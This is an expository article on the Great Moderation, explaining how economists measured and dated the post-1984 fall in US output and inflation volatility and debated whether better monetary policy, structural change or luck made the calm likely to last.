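# The Great Moderation and the inference that economic calm would last

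## What economists measure when they say the economy has become calmer

The Great Moderation is economists' name for the fall in the volatility of output growth and inflation in the United States and most other rich countries from about 1984. Volatility is the size of the typical fluctuations in a series. In his speech *The Great Moderation*, Bernanke (2004), then a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, put the drop at about half for output growth and about two thirds for inflation. *The Two Greatest. Great Recession vs. Great Moderation* (Gadea-Rivas, Gómez-Loscos and Pérez-Quirós, 2014) describes a basic consensus among macroeconomists before 2008 that this calm was "virtually permanent". In December 2007 the United States entered its worst recession since the 1930s. The calm had been real and economists had measured it well, but they were wrong to infer that it would last.

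### Growth, recession and the standard deviation

Economists usually measure output by gross domestic product. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, defines it in the glossary entry *Gross domestic product (GDP)* as the value of the final goods and services that the country produces. Economists take out the effect of rising prices to get real GDP, and economic growth is the percentage change in real GDP. Inflation is the percentage rise in prices in general.

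Growth figures come in several forms that are not directly comparable. In a BEA example, real GDP rose from $10,493.1 billion in the third quarter of 2003 to $10,597.1 billion in the fourth, a quarterly rate of 1.0 percent. American headlines use the annual rate, which is what growth would be if the same pace continued for four quarters. In this example it is 4.0 percent, because 1.0099 to the fourth power is 1.040. The 4.3 percent in BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) is also an annual rate, and the economy grew by a little over 1 percent in those three months. Four-quarter growth compares a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, so it reflects a year-long slump in full but barely changes when a poor quarter is followed by a quick rebound.

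The standard deviation sums up how far a series strays from its own average. Suppose growth over four quarters runs 2, 0, 2 and 0 percent. The average is 1, every quarter lies one point away from it, and the standard deviation is 1. If growth runs 1.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5 the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 0.5. (When the distances differ, one squares them, averages the squares, which gives the variance, and takes the square root.)

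The size of the moderation, measured by the standard deviation of growth, depends somewhat on how growth is calculated. Labonte (2008), in *Why Has the Economy Become Less Volatile?*, a briefing for the US Congress, used quarterly growth at annual rates and found that the standard deviation fell by a little over half, from 4.4 points for 1959 to 1983 to 2.1 for 1984 to mid-2008. Stock and Watson (2003), in *Has the Business Cycle Changed and Why?*, used four-quarter growth and found a fall of about 41 percent, from 2.71 points for 1960 to 1983 to 1.59 for 1984 to 2001.

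A recession is different because a committee decides when one has happened. *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* describes how the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, dates American recessions. Its committee looks for a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months, but an extreme result on one of these criteria can make up for a weak result on another. The collapse of early 2020 therefore counts as a recession, although it lasted only two months. Journalists often define a recession as two consecutive quarters of falling GDP, but GDP did not fall for two quarters in a row during the 2001 recession.

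Recessions also differ greatly in depth. The economist John Wood puts the fall in real GDP at a third for 1929 to 1933, 10 percent for 1937 to 1938 and 3.2 percent for 1973 to 1975. For the recession of 2007 to 2009, he gives 4.7 percent, while Weinberg gives 4.3 percent in *The Great Recession and Its Aftermath*.

A recession is an actual decline, not merely slow growth. If average growth stays the same and the swings around it shrink, growth falls below zero less often, so recessions become rarer. Stock and Watson make this point, and the arithmetic is sound, but the later overconfidence also started from it.

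### Shocks and propagation

Growth fluctuates partly because things hit the economy, such as a jump in the price of oil, and partly because the economy spreads the effects of each blow over the following quarters. The simplest equation that keeps these apart is a first-order autoregression:

y(t) = a + b·y(t−1) + e(t)

Here y(t) is growth in quarter t and y(t−1) is growth in the quarter before. The shock e(t) is the part of growth that the equation does not predict from the past, so in practice economists measure it as the forecast error. The number b is how much of one quarter's growth carries over into the next, which is the simplest form of propagation. The constant a only sets the average.

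If b = 0.5, a shock that lowers growth by 2 points in one quarter leaves it 1 point below normal in the next, then 0.5, then 0.25, and output ends up about 4 percent lower than it would have been. If b = 0.2, the same shock lowers growth by 2 points, then 0.4, then 0.08, and output ends up 2.5 percent lower.

The volatility of growth follows from the two ingredients. The shock has no connection with last quarter's growth, so the variances add up: the variance of y equals b² times the variance of y, plus the variance of e. Solving for y gives

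SD(y) = SD(e) / √(1 − b²)

where SD is the standard deviation. With SD(e) = 1 and b = 0.6, growth has a standard deviation of 1.25. Halve the shocks and it drops to 0.625. Leave the shocks alone and cut b all the way to zero, and it drops only to 1, because in this equation even an economy that recovers at once still takes the full blow in the quarter when it lands.

Blanchard and Simon (2001), in *The Long and Large Decline in U.S. Output Volatility*, fitted the equation to quarterly American data. For 1947 to 1981 they estimated b at 0.31 and the standard deviation of the shocks at 1.12 percent. For 1982 to 2000 the estimates were 0.48 and 0.56 percent. The shocks therefore halved in size, while persistence, if anything, rose. Average growth hardly changed, at 0.87 percent a quarter in the first period and 0.85 percent in the second. Even removing persistence entirely from the first period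 would have lowered the volatility of growth by only 5 percent.

One equation with one variable leaves out much of the economy. Stock and Watson used four variables (growth, inflation, the Federal Reserve's policy interest rate and commodity prices) and predicted each from recent values of all four. They then calculated how volatile growth would have been with the shocks of one period and the propagation of the other. The table shows their results beside those of the same exercise on Blanchard and Simon's estimates, which uses the formula above.

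| Combination | Quarterly growth, Blanchard and Simon's equation | Four-quarter growth, Stock and Watson's model |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier shocks, earlier propagation | 1.18 | 2.76 |
| Earlier shocks, later propagation | 1.28 | 2.63 |
| Later shocks, earlier propagation | 0.59 | 1.48 |
| Later shocks, later propagation | 0.64 | 1.43 |

Growth calms down wherever the later shocks go in, and the choice of propagation makes little difference. (The higher b after 1982 also helps to explain why four-quarter growth calmed less than quarterly growth. When neighbouring quarters resemble each other more, their deviations add up over a year instead of cancelling.)

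Smaller values of e don't necessarily mean that smaller disturbances hit the economy, because e is whatever part of growth the model fails to forecast. If firms or central bankers get better at absorbing a disturbance within the quarter in which it occurs, growth strays less from the forecast and the model records a smaller shock. Labonte reports that Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, raised roughly this objection. Blanchard and Simon also caution that output responds to many kinds of shock, each with its own dynamics, and a single b blends them all.

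### Regimes, breaks and why the cause matters

A regime is a period in which the process generating the data keeps the same properties, and a structural break is a date when those properties change. In the equation, a, b or the standard deviation of e has one value before the break and another after it.

Gadea-Rivas and colleagues test for a break in volatility using the forecast errors. They fit the autoregression, take the absolute size of each error, and compare the average size before and after a candidate date. They repeat this for every other candidate date except those near the ends of the sample, where too few observations lie on one side. The date with the largest gap is the most likely break. Because the search chose this date, the gap must be larger to count as evidence of a break than it would if someone had named the date in advance.

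Such a test can show that something changed without showing what. The 2023 paper *Disentangling Structural Breaks in Factor Models for Macroeconomic Data* illustrates this difficulty.

One paper condenses many economic series into a few common factors and finds that the variance of those factors fell by over 60 percent after the break. Smaller shocks, which economists in this debate call "good luck", could explain a fall of that size. So could a change in the coefficients that carry shocks forward, which would look more like "good policy".

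Whether the calm is likely to last depends on its cause. Bernanke sorted the explanations into structural change, better policy and good luck. If firms have learned to manage their inventories more smoothly with computers, they are unlikely to lose that ability. If central bankers have learned to control inflation, the calm should last as long as they remember how, a condition Bernanke himself attached. If the shocks merely happened to be smaller, nothing keeps them small, and Bernanke granted that volatility might then return to the levels of the 1970s. Labonte, writing in August 2008, suggested that Congress might want to entrench recent monetary practice if better policy had produced the calm, but guard against complacency and cut the deficit while times were good if luck had.

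### Four claims

A statement that the economy has become calmer can carry any of four claims, each going further than the one before it:

1. Fluctuations were smaller in the sample, that is, in the years on record.
2. The process behind them had changed.
3. The change would last.
4. Severe downturns had become rare.

A river's water level illustrates how each claim can be true while the next is false. Suppose the level swings half as much in one decade as in the decade before, so claim 1 holds. If the river and its climate are unchanged and the decade happened to bring few storms, claim 2 is false. If instead farmers upstream hold a ten-year licence to draw off water in the wet months, the process has changed, but the old swings will return when the licence expires, so claim 3 is false. If engineers build a permanent dam, the everyday swings are gone for good, but the dam cannot hold back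 a once-in-a-century flood. Such floods come as often as before, so claim 4 is false, and they may do more damage if people have since built houses on the low ground.

The word "luck" can make it hard to distinguish the storm-free decade from the ten-year licence. Under the good-luck hypothesis, the economy's shocks came from a distribution with a smaller spread, so the process did change and claim 2 is true, but claim 3 is in doubt. Labonte's remark that 22 years may not contain a representative sample of shocks is closer to the storm-free decade.

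The standard deviation can mislead in the step between claims 3 and 4. In a hypothetical old economy, growth alternates between 2 percent and zero for 100 quarters, so output never shrinks and the standard deviation of growth is 1 percentage point. In a new economy, growth alternates between 1.5 and 0.5 percent for 98 quarters, and then output falls by 3 percent in each of the next two. Over all 100 quarters the new economy's standard deviation is 0.75, so by this measure it is still calmer, even though it had a slump of nearly 6 percent and the old one had none. An economist measuring just before the slump would have found 0.5.

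Inferring from measured calm that disasters are rare requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution of shocks. Blanchard and Simon drew shocks from a normal distribution (a bell curve) and simulated 100,000 quarters from each of their two equations. The average expansion lasted 17 quarters with the earlier estimates and 51 with the later ones. When they put the old, larger shocks into the later equation, the average fell to 14. Inferring rarity from calm in this way is reasonable for ordinary recessions. With the same estimates, a normal distribution implies that growth is negative in about 23 percent of quarters before 1982 and about 9 percent after.

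The same curve implies that output will shrink by 2 percent in about one of every 250,000 quarters. Nineteen years of data are too few to test that estimate. Blanchard and Simon looked for traces of rare, large shocks, found little sign of them, and concluded that the decline in volatility lay in the "routine" quarter-to-quarter changes. But a search for rare events has little statistical power in a sample that may contain none, so theirs could reveal little about tail risk, the chance of rare and very bad outcomes.

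Claims 1 and 2 have held up far better than claim 4. Conversable Economist (2014), the economist Timothy Taylor's blog, reports that Jason Furman, then President Obama's chief economic adviser, found that the short-term swings in many series had stayed small even after the Great Recession. In a VoxEU column, Gadea-Rivas and colleagues reported no second break in the volatility of American growth after 2008, even when they added 15 years of simulated data with the properties of the recession. But they could not reject the hypothesis that growth during the Great Recession came from the same distribution as growth during the recessions before 1984, which suggests that the calm was confined to expansions.

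## 1990 to 2002: how the drop in volatility was found

Federal Reserve staff seem to have noticed the calm first. The earliest analysis that Stock and Watson knew of is an unpublished internal memo that Gilchrist and Kashyap, two staff economists at the Board of Governors, wrote in 1990, about six years after the calm began. The press took up the idea before academic economists had published tests of it. In November 1996 the *Wall Street Journal* described a growing consensus that the "big, bad business cycle has been tamed".

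McConnell and Perez Quiros (1998), in *Output Fluctuations in the United States*, quoted that line and called such claims premature. Both worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (Perez Quiros later wrote with Gadea-Rivas as Pérez-Quirós). They began with a model of recessions that the econometrician James Hamilton had proposed in 1989. In this Markov-switching model, growth switches between a high average rate in expansions and a low one in recessions, and each quarter the economy has a fixed probability of moving to the other state. The recessions that Hamilton estimated with it matched the NBER's dates well.

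McConnell and Perez Quiros let the size of the shocks switch too. The estimated states then stopped following recessions and expansions and switched only once, in the early 1980s, from large shocks to small ones. The fall in volatility was so large that it outweighed the difference between expansions and recessions.

The calm also made the original model worse at detecting recessions. In a revised version of *Output Fluctuations in the United States*, McConnell and Perez Quiros (2000) estimated the model on data up to mid-1999, assuming shocks of constant size, and it almost entirely missed the recession of 1990 to 1991. Output had fallen too little for the recession to stand out by the standards of the more volatile decades. When they allowed the size of the shocks to change, the recession showed up clearly.

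### One date, two accounts of what changed

Kim and Nelson (1999), in *Has The U.S. Economy Become More Stable?*, used Bayesian methods, which start from prior probabilities and update them with the data, and found that the most probable date for a break was the first quarter of 1984. McConnell and Perez Quiros independently arrived at the same quarter using a classical significance test.

The two pairs disagreed about what had changed. In *Has The U.S. Economy Become More Stable?* Kim and Nelson concluded that the gap between growth in booms and growth in recessions had narrowed, and that this mattered at least as much as any fall in the volatility of shocks. McConnell and Perez Quiros found smaller shocks and no significant change in the gap. A narrower gap makes recessions milder relative to booms, but if only the shocks shrink, a recession can be as deep as before, even though growth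 varies less from quarter to quarter on either side of it.

McConnell and Perez Quiros estimated that output shrinks by 0.68 percent a quarter in recessions under the volatile regime and by 0.54 percent in recessions under the calm one. The standard errors were 0.48 and 0.31, so the difference could easily be due to chance. They wrote that it was too soon to tell whether recessions had become less severe, and they were right, since the calm part of their sample contained only one recession, that of 1990 to 1991. Claim 4, that severe downturns had become rare, therefore had almost no data behind it in 2000.

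Neither model could provide much evidence for claim 3 either. In *Has There Been a Change in the Volatility of Real GDP?*, a comment on the McConnell and Perez Quiros paper, Nelson notes that the calm regime in the Kim and Nelson model is an "absorbing state", which the economy can enter but never leave. Kim and Nelson therefore assumed that the calm was permanent and did not estimate whether it was. McConnell and Perez Quiros did let the economy return to large shocks, and estimated the probability of staying calm from one quarter to the next at 0.99, with a standard error of 0.01. At 0.99, a calm regime lasts 100 quarters on average, or 25 years. At 0.98 the average is 50 quarters, and at 1.00 the regime never ends. The data contained only one switch to calm and no return yet, so they could not narrow this range much further.

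### How to find a break without knowing its date

McConnell and Perez Quiros's test became the standard way to show the moderation. It is the search through forecast errors that Gadea-Rivas and colleagues later reran, and on the original data it went as follows:

1. Fit the autoregression to growth. On data from spring 1953 to spring 1999, their forecast for each quarter was 0.50 percent plus 0.34 times the previous quarter's growth.
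2. Take the absolute size of each forecast error and multiply it by the square root of π/2, about 1.25. If growth was 1 percent last quarter and 0.2 percent this quarter, the forecast was 0.84, the error is 0.64 and the scaled error is 0.80.
3. For every date in the middle 70 percent of the sample, which here means about 130 quarters from 1960 to 1992, compute a statistic that measures the gap between the average scaled errors before and after it against the scatter of the errors. Keep the date with the largest statistic.

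Step 2 multiplies the absolute errors by 1.25 to estimate the standard deviation, because the average absolute error is about 0.8 of the standard deviation when errors are normally distributed. Squared errors could also be used, but a few extreme quarters can dominate their average, and absolute values are more robust when the errors are not quite normal.

McConnell and Perez Quiros tested about 130 possible break dates, and the largest statistic was 17.80, at the first quarter of 1984. If that date had been chosen in advance, a statistic above 3.84 would have been enough, because chance alone exceeds that only one time in twenty. A search over many dates needs a higher threshold, because even a series with constant volatility has some stretch that is quieter by chance, and testing every date will pick it out. Neighbouring dates split the data in almost the same way, so the threshold cannot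 be calculated as if the tests were independent. In 1993 the econometrician Donald Andrews worked out how large the largest statistic tends to get when nothing has changed. For a search over the middle 70 percent of the sample, the one-in-twenty threshold is a little under 9.

McConnell and Perez Quiros simulated 1,000 samples without a break in volatility, and only about four produced a statistic as large as 17.80, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance. They ran the same search on the other two parts of the equation, average growth and the carry-over from one quarter to the next, and found no break in either. They also found no second break in volatility when they searched the years before and after 1984 separately.

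By the estimates in the 1998 version, the standard deviation of the shocks roughly halved in 1984, as Blanchard and Simon also found. Output grew by more than 1.5 percent in about 30 percent of quarters up to 1983, but in only two of the 62 quarters afterwards (3.2 percent). It shrank in 22 percent of quarters before the break and in three quarters (4.8 percent) after it. The 1998 version advised policymakers to regard extreme movements in output as much less likely than they had been twenty or thirty years earlier. That advice already assumes that the new regime will last, and it is slightly at odds with the paper's caution about recessions.

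### Why it took years to see

Shocks after early 1984 were less than half their former size. An economist who suspected a change at that date could have confirmed it with an ordinary comparison of variances after about two years of new data. But nobody had a reason to suspect that date, and economists who have to search for the date of a change need to wait longer.

Much of the delay arises because the test excludes dates in the last 15 percent of the sample. With data that start in spring 1953, the test could not have picked 1984, the right date, until the data ran to the third quarter of 1989. The memo by Gilchrist and Kashyap followed a few months later, in 1990, and the first published articles came in 1999 and 2000, about fifteen years after the break.

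Simpler measures were also slow to show the drop. Blanchard and Simon measured volatility as the standard deviation over a rolling window of 20 quarters, and the drop appeared only around 1986, when enough of the volatile quarters had left the window. Figures by decade would have hidden the change for longer. Stock and Watson put the standard deviation of four-quarter growth at 2.0 points in the 1960s, 2.7 in the 1970s, 2.6 in the 1980s and 1.5 from 1990 to 2001. In 1990, the 1980s would have looked almost as volatile as the 1970s, because the recessions at the start of the decade outweighed the calm at its end.

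The same delay applies to dating a return of volatility, and it lengthens as the sample grows, because 15 percent of a longer sample is more quarters. If large shocks had come back for good at the start of 2000, this test could not have dated their return before the third quarter of 2008. So for most of the years when economists were confident that the moderation would last, their usual test could not have dated its end. Gadea-Rivas and colleagues mention that in 2003 Andrews proposed a test for breaks at the very end of a sample, though it allows for only one break.

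### How widely the calm had spread

Stock and Watson tested 168 quarterly series from 1959 to 2001, covering output, employment, housing, inventories, prices, interest rates and credit. They rejected the hypothesis that the volatility of the shocks was constant in two thirds of the series, and found a significant break in volatility between 1983 and 1985 in about 40 percent of all the series. The typical series had a standard deviation in the 1990s that was 0.73 times its standard deviation over the whole period.

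The drop was uneven. From 1984 the standard deviation was 48 percent of its earlier value for changes in the inflation rate, 52 percent for housing investment, 62 percent for employment and 87 percent for business investment. Changes in the interest rate on ten-year government bonds became slightly more volatile. McConnell and Perez Quiros had traced the break to the production of durable goods such as cars and machinery, but Stock and Watson found breaks in many other parts of the economy.

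For growth in GDP itself, Stock and Watson estimated a break in the second quarter of 1983, a little before the usual date, with a 67 percent confidence interval from the last quarter of 1982 to the third quarter of 1985. The more usual 95 percent interval ran from early 1982 to the end of 1989, and they considered intervals of that kind too wide to be informative. A break common to several series is easier to date than a break in one, so they also estimated joint models of three to five components of GDP. The estimated break dates fell between the end of 1982 and the start of 1984.

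So many series calmed down within a few years that a fluke of measurement is very unlikely. This pattern supports claim 2 as well as claim 1, but it supports claim 3 less than the count of 168 series might suggest. Most of these series follow the same national business cycle, so if one cause produced the calm, many of them could become volatile again at once when that cause ended.

### A break or a trend

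Blanchard and Simon argued that volatility had declined gradually since the 1950s, with an interruption in the 1970s, rather than dropping once in the 1980s. By their rolling measure, the standard deviation of quarterly growth was about 1.5 percent in the early 1950s and less than 0.5 percent in the late 1990s. It rose from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s and then fell sharply. They plotted the same curve with a smooth downward trend and again with a single step down in 1986, and conceded that the step could also fit the general pattern.

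Their case rested largely on inflation, which had been unusually volatile in the years of the interruption. To check that the link was not a coincidence specific to the United States, they compared six of the G7 countries (all but Japan), allowing for shocks that hit all of them in the same quarter, such as jumps in oil prices. An extra point of inflation volatility went with about two thirds of a point of extra output volatility, while the level of inflation made no difference. After they removed the effect of inflation volatility, output volatility declined fairly steadily from 1960 on. They acknowledged that the link need not be causal, because better monetary policy, for example, could have reduced both.

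Stock and Watson tested whether volatility had fallen gradually or in a single step by modelling the size of each forecast error with a constant, a time trend and a step at an unknown date. For GDP, the trend was not significant (p = 0.63), whereas the step was significant at the 1 percent level and was dated to the same quarter with or without the trend. The step also fitted housing investment better, but the trend better fitted the production of nondurable goods and total consumption, the largest part of GDP.

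Stock and Watson concluded that the evidence favoured a break over a straight-line trend. For GDP that seems right, though their test is less decisive than its p-values suggest. Blanchard and Simon had proposed a declining trend interrupted by a temporary rise in volatility, and the steep fall after that rise would also look like a break. Stock and Watson's data also begin in 1959, after much of the early decline. However, Blanchard and Simon themselves attribute part of that early decline to government spending, which swung violently during the Korean War and then settled. McConnell and Perez Quiros, whose data start in 1953, found no sign of an earlier calm regime that the economy had left in the 1970s and re-entered in the 1980s.

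In 2000, the two readings implied different forecasts of volatility for 2010. On the trend reading, volatility had fallen by a factor of three in nearly fifty years, or about a fifth per decade, so a standard deviation of 0.5 in 2000 would become 0.4 in 2010. Another bout of unstable inflation might raise it for a time, but it would then return to the trend. On the break reading, the best guess for 2010 was still 0.5. But whatever changed around 1984 could change back, and volatility would then rise to somewhere near its old level of about 1.2 and stay there.

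The trend reading was more comforting because it traced the calm back fifty years instead of fifteen, and Blanchard and Simon thought a major reversal unlikely. But in his 1960 presidential address to the American Economic Association, Arthur Burns had already argued that the shift to services, better capital markets and the income tax were making the economy steadier and would continue to do so. Blanchard and Simon credit him with being right about the trend, yet volatility began to rise within the decade and remained high until the mid-1980s, a period that included Burns's own years as chairman of the Federal Reserve for most of the 1970s.

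### Other countries and older data

In 1998 McConnell and Perez Quiros found no break in volatility in the other G7 countries at the time of the American one. In 2001 Blanchard and Simon reported that volatility had fallen in every G7 country except Japan. The two findings are compatible because the declines came at different times, earlier in Germany than in the United States and later in Canada. In the early 1960s the standard deviation of quarterly growth ranged from a little under 1 percent in the United States to about 1.5 percent in Germany, and by the late 1990s it was around 0.5 percent in all six countries. Gadea-Rivas and colleagues cite two studies from 2005 that found breaks across the G7 and Australia.

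Volatility fell at different times in different countries. This is some evidence against pure luck, since a worldwide run of small shocks should have reduced volatility everywhere at about the same time. It is also evidence against any explanation that depends on events specific to the United States in 1984.

In Japan volatility fell until the late 1980s, much as it did elsewhere, and then rose through the 1990s until it was higher than in the 1960s. The rise coincided with the country's long slump. Blanchard and Simon called the coincidence intriguing and suggested possible causes, including that interest rates could not go below zero, but they did not pursue them and left Japan out of their regression. Yet Japan was the most relevant case available in 2001 for judging whether a moderation can end, because it was a rich economy where volatility had fallen for over two decades and then risen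 again.

Older American data put the 1984 drop in volatility in historical context, though economists have long disputed how comparable figures from before the Second World War are with later ones. *Changes in Business Cycles* (1999) compares the years before the First World War with those after the Second and finds that the volatility of annual figures and the average severity of recessions had declined only slightly, while recessions had become somewhat less frequent. *The Great Moderation in historical perspective. Is it that great?* (Gadea Rivas, Gómez Loscos and Pérez Quirós, 2020) uses quarterly data starting in 1875, a series more than twice as long as the one in which economists first found the 1984 break, and finds changes in volatility around 1946 and 1984.

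The two results need not conflict, because the years before 1946 in the longer series include the Great Depression and both world wars, which a comparison of peacetime before 1914 with peacetime after 1945 leaves out. The longer series shows three volatility regimes in the United States since 1875. The first lasted at least 71 years and the second lasted 38. Two completed regimes are very little evidence of how long the third, which began in 1984, would last.

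## 1998 to 2008: explanations that implied the calm would last

Economists who expected the calm to continue had little history to go on, so they needed a cause that would also continue. Between about 1998 and 2008, they mainly proposed two. Some argued that central banks had learned to set interest rates better, and others that the structure of the economy had changed, through leaner inventories, a larger share of services or easier credit.

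### The Taylor rule and the Taylor principle

The Federal Reserve acts on the economy mainly through the federal funds rate, the interest rate that banks charge each other for overnight loans. Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, proposed a formula for setting it, which economists now call the Taylor rule:

r = p + 0.5y + 0.5(p − 2) + 2

Here r is the federal funds rate, p is inflation over the past four quarters, and y is the percentage by which real GDP exceeds its trend. The 2 inside the brackets is the inflation target, and the 2 at the end is the normal level of the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus inflation. With inflation at 2 percent and GDP on trend, the formula gives a rate of 4 percent. The formula simplifies to r = 1 + 1.5p + 0.5y, so with inflation at 5 percent and GDP 1 percent above trend, the rate should be 9 percent.

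Taylor, a Stanford economist, chose round figures for these numbers instead of estimating them. Simulations with nine models of the world economy had suggested that central banks stabilise output and prices better by reacting to both directly than by reacting to the money supply or the exchange rate, but the models disagreed about how strong the reaction should be. His figures closely matched the Fed's decisions from 1987 to 1992, except in 1987, when the Fed lowered rates after the stock market crash. He did not want central bankers to apply the formula mechanically, and gave that crash as a case in which they would need more than a simple rule.

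The response to inflation, 1.5, matters most for stability. The Taylor principle requires this number to exceed 1. Suppose inflation is 2 percent and the interest rate is 4 percent when a jump in import prices takes inflation to 4 percent. If the central bank raises its rate by 0.8 points for each extra point of inflation, the rate goes to 5.6 percent. The bank appears to have tightened, but the real interest rate has fallen from 2 percent to 1.6. Borrowing is cheaper, so households and firms spend more, businesses find it easier to raise prices, and inflation rises again. If the bank instead raises its rate by 1.5 points for each extra point, the rate goes to 7 percent, the real rate rises to 3 percent, spending weakens and inflation comes down.

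The table covers both banks for ten years. It assumes that inflation rises by half a point the next year for each point the real rate is below 2 percent, and falls by half a point for each point it is above.

| Year | Inflation, response of 0.8 | Real rate | Inflation, response of 1.5 | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
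| 5 | 5.2 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

With the weak response, the gap between inflation and the 2 percent target grows by a tenth every year, even though import prices jumped only once. With the strong response, the gap shrinks by a quarter every year. The half-point is arbitrary, and with a smaller figure inflation would move more slowly in both cases but in the same direction.

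Taylor (1999), in *A Historical Analysis of Monetary Policy Rules*, fitted his interest-rate rule to past decisions and found that in the years of high inflation the Fed had violated the principle that the rate should rise by more than inflation. From 1960 to 1979 the federal funds rate rose by 0.81 points for each point of inflation, compared with 1.53 from 1987 to 1997. The response to output rose from 0.25 to 0.77. If inflation had risen from 2 to 4 percent with GDP on trend, the earlier policy would have lowered the real rate by about 0.4 points, and the later policy would have raised it by about 1.1.

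Taylor considered whether a calmer economy had changed the Fed's behaviour, rather than the reverse. He rejected this because he read the historical record as showing Fed officials learning over many years from research, outside critics and their own experience. His comparison of three eras is less convincing. Under the gold standard, from 1879 to 1914, short-term interest rates hardly responded to inflation, yet inflation was less persistent than in the 1970s. Taylor attributes this to gold tying American prices to those of other countries. That is plausible, but if one of the three eras needs a separate explanation, the match between responsiveness and stability rests mostly on the other two.

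### Inflation that people cause by expecting it

If a central bank responds too weakly to inflation, the economy can become unstable even without a shock like the jump in import prices in the example above. Suppose people come to expect 4 percent inflation instead of 2 for no good reason, and the central bank raises its interest rate by 0.8 points for each additional point of expected inflation. The real rate, measured against expected inflation, falls by 0.4 points, so people spend more, prices rise, and the expectation comes true. If the bank had raised its rate by 1.5 points per point instead, the real rate would have risen, spending would have fallen, and the expectation would have proved wrong.

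Economists call an economy indeterminate when expectations can fulfil themselves, and they call groundless changes in expectations sunspots. Sunspots matter to the debate over the moderation because a wave of self-fulfilling inflation would appear in economists' models as a large shock. A central bank that began to obey the Taylor principle would prevent such waves, so shocks would look smaller for as long as the bank kept to that policy.

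Clarida, Gali and Gertler (1998), in *Monetary Policy Rules and Macroeconomic Stability*, estimated how the Fed's target interest rate responded to expected inflation before and after October 1979, two months after Paul Volcker became chairman. In the main estimates of the version published in 2000, the Fed raised its target by 0.83 percentage points for each one-point rise in expected inflation before Volcker, and by 2.15 points under him and his successor, Alan Greenspan. When the three economists put the two policies into a simple model, the earlier one allowed persistent, self-fulfilling fluctuations in inflation and output, and the later one did not.

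That result depends on estimating the policy first and then checking what it would do in a model. In *Testing for Indeterminacy*, Lubik and Schorfheide (2003) estimated the whole model together and allowed it to be either determinate or indeterminate, so that the data could help decide between the two. They concluded that policy after 1982 was consistent with a determinate economy and that policy before Volcker was not. Their 2004 article added that indeterminacy had substantially changed how shocks spread before 1979. An earlier version, however, reported that sunspots might have contributed a good deal to the volatility of inflation and interest rates but had essentially no effect on output. If so, ending them would explain calmer inflation much better than calmer growth.

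A test for indeterminacy also requires the right model. Variables in an indeterminate economy are correlated over time in more complicated ways, and economists whose model omits an ordinary channel of propagation can mistake its effects for indeterminacy. Castelnuovo and Fanelli (2011) note that economists using different models have reached different conclusions about the years before Volcker.

### What the Federal Reserve could see at the time

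Taylor, like Clarida and colleagues, used revised data, but Fed officials in the 1970s had to work from preliminary figures and their own forecasts. They also needed to estimate the output gap, the difference between what the economy produces and what it can sustain without driving up inflation. Officials were slow to recognise that productivity growth had slowed in the late 1960s and early 1970s, so they greatly overestimated how much the economy could produce.

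Orphanides (2001), in *Monetary Policy Rules, Macroeconomic Stability and Inflation*, estimated the rule from the forecasts that Fed staff had prepared for the policy committee. The response to inflation was 1.64 before Volcker and 1.80 after, so by this estimate the Fed had followed the Taylor principle in both periods. The response to the output gap fell from 0.57 to 0.27, the only statistically significant change in the rule.

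The revised data can make a strong response look weak. Suppose forecast inflation rises by 1 point while officials come to believe that the output gap has fallen by 2 points. Under the earlier estimates, they raise the interest rate by 1.64 points for inflation and lower it by 1.14 for the gap, a net rise of 0.5. An economist whose revised figures show no change in the gap would conclude that the Fed raised the rate by only half a point for each point of inflation. The data roughly fit this pattern. Before Volcker, officials tended to perceive a lower output gap when they forecast higher inflation (a correlation of −0.54), while the revised gap had almost no connection with those forecasts. When Orphanides left the perceived gap out of the equation, the estimated response to inflation dropped from 1.64 to 0.94.

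He still blames the Fed for the inflation of the 1970s. From 1966 to mid-1979, officials put the output gap 4.9 points too low on average. Because the Fed moved the interest rate by 0.57 points for each point of the gap, this error kept the rate about 2.8 points lower than it would otherwise have been. Inflation then had to rise until the Fed's response to it made up the difference. Each extra point of inflation raised the real rate by only 0.64 points, so inflation had to settle about 4.4 points above target, or above 6 percent if the Fed aimed at 2. With the policy estimated for the years after 1979, the same error would have left inflation about 1.7 points above target.

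The estimate of 1.64 has a standard error of 0.38, so it is less than two standard errors above 1 and does not rule out a response that was too weak. But Orphanides (2002), in *Monetary-Policy Rules and the Great Inflation*, supported the argument in another way. He applied Taylor's formula, with unemployment in place of the output gap, to the Fed's forecasts from 1969 to 1979. It gave interest rates very close to those the Fed had set. The formula gave a tighter policy, which might have prevented the inflation, only when he used revised data.

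If Orphanides is right, the fact that the Fed now followed the Taylor rule was not enough reason to expect the calm to last, because a central bank can follow the rule faithfully and still produce the inflation of the 1970s if it misjudges the economy badly enough. He advised central banks to concentrate on inflation and accept that they cannot measure the output gap well enough to base policy on it.

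Bernanke replied in a footnote to his 2004 speech that the dispute was important, but that it might bear more on what policymakers thought they were doing than on whether their policy was in fact inefficient or destabilising. He saw little doubt that the policy was. This answers the historical point, since Orphanides agrees that policy destabilised the economy, but it gives less support to the forecast that the calm would last. A central bank can check fairly easily that it still responds strongly to inflation, but it may learn only years later that it has misjudged how much the economy can produce.

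### Bernanke's case for better policy

Bernanke's speech is the fullest statement of the view that policy produced much of the moderation. It starts from the trade-off a central bank faces when a jump in oil prices raises inflation and lowers output at the same time. Raising interest rates contains inflation but deepens the fall in output, and lowering them does the reverse. (Shocks to demand pose no such choice, because offsetting them steadies both.) A central bank that already makes the best possible decisions can therefore reduce the volatility of inflation only by accepting more volatile output. The best combinations it can reach form a downward-sloping line on a graph, called the Taylor curve.

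A central bank that simply came to care more about inflation would move along the curve, and output would become more volatile. But inflation and output had both become less volatile, so greater toughness on inflation cannot by itself explain the moderation. Bernanke marked the volatile years as point A and the calm years as point B, where both were less volatile, and described two ways of getting from A to B.

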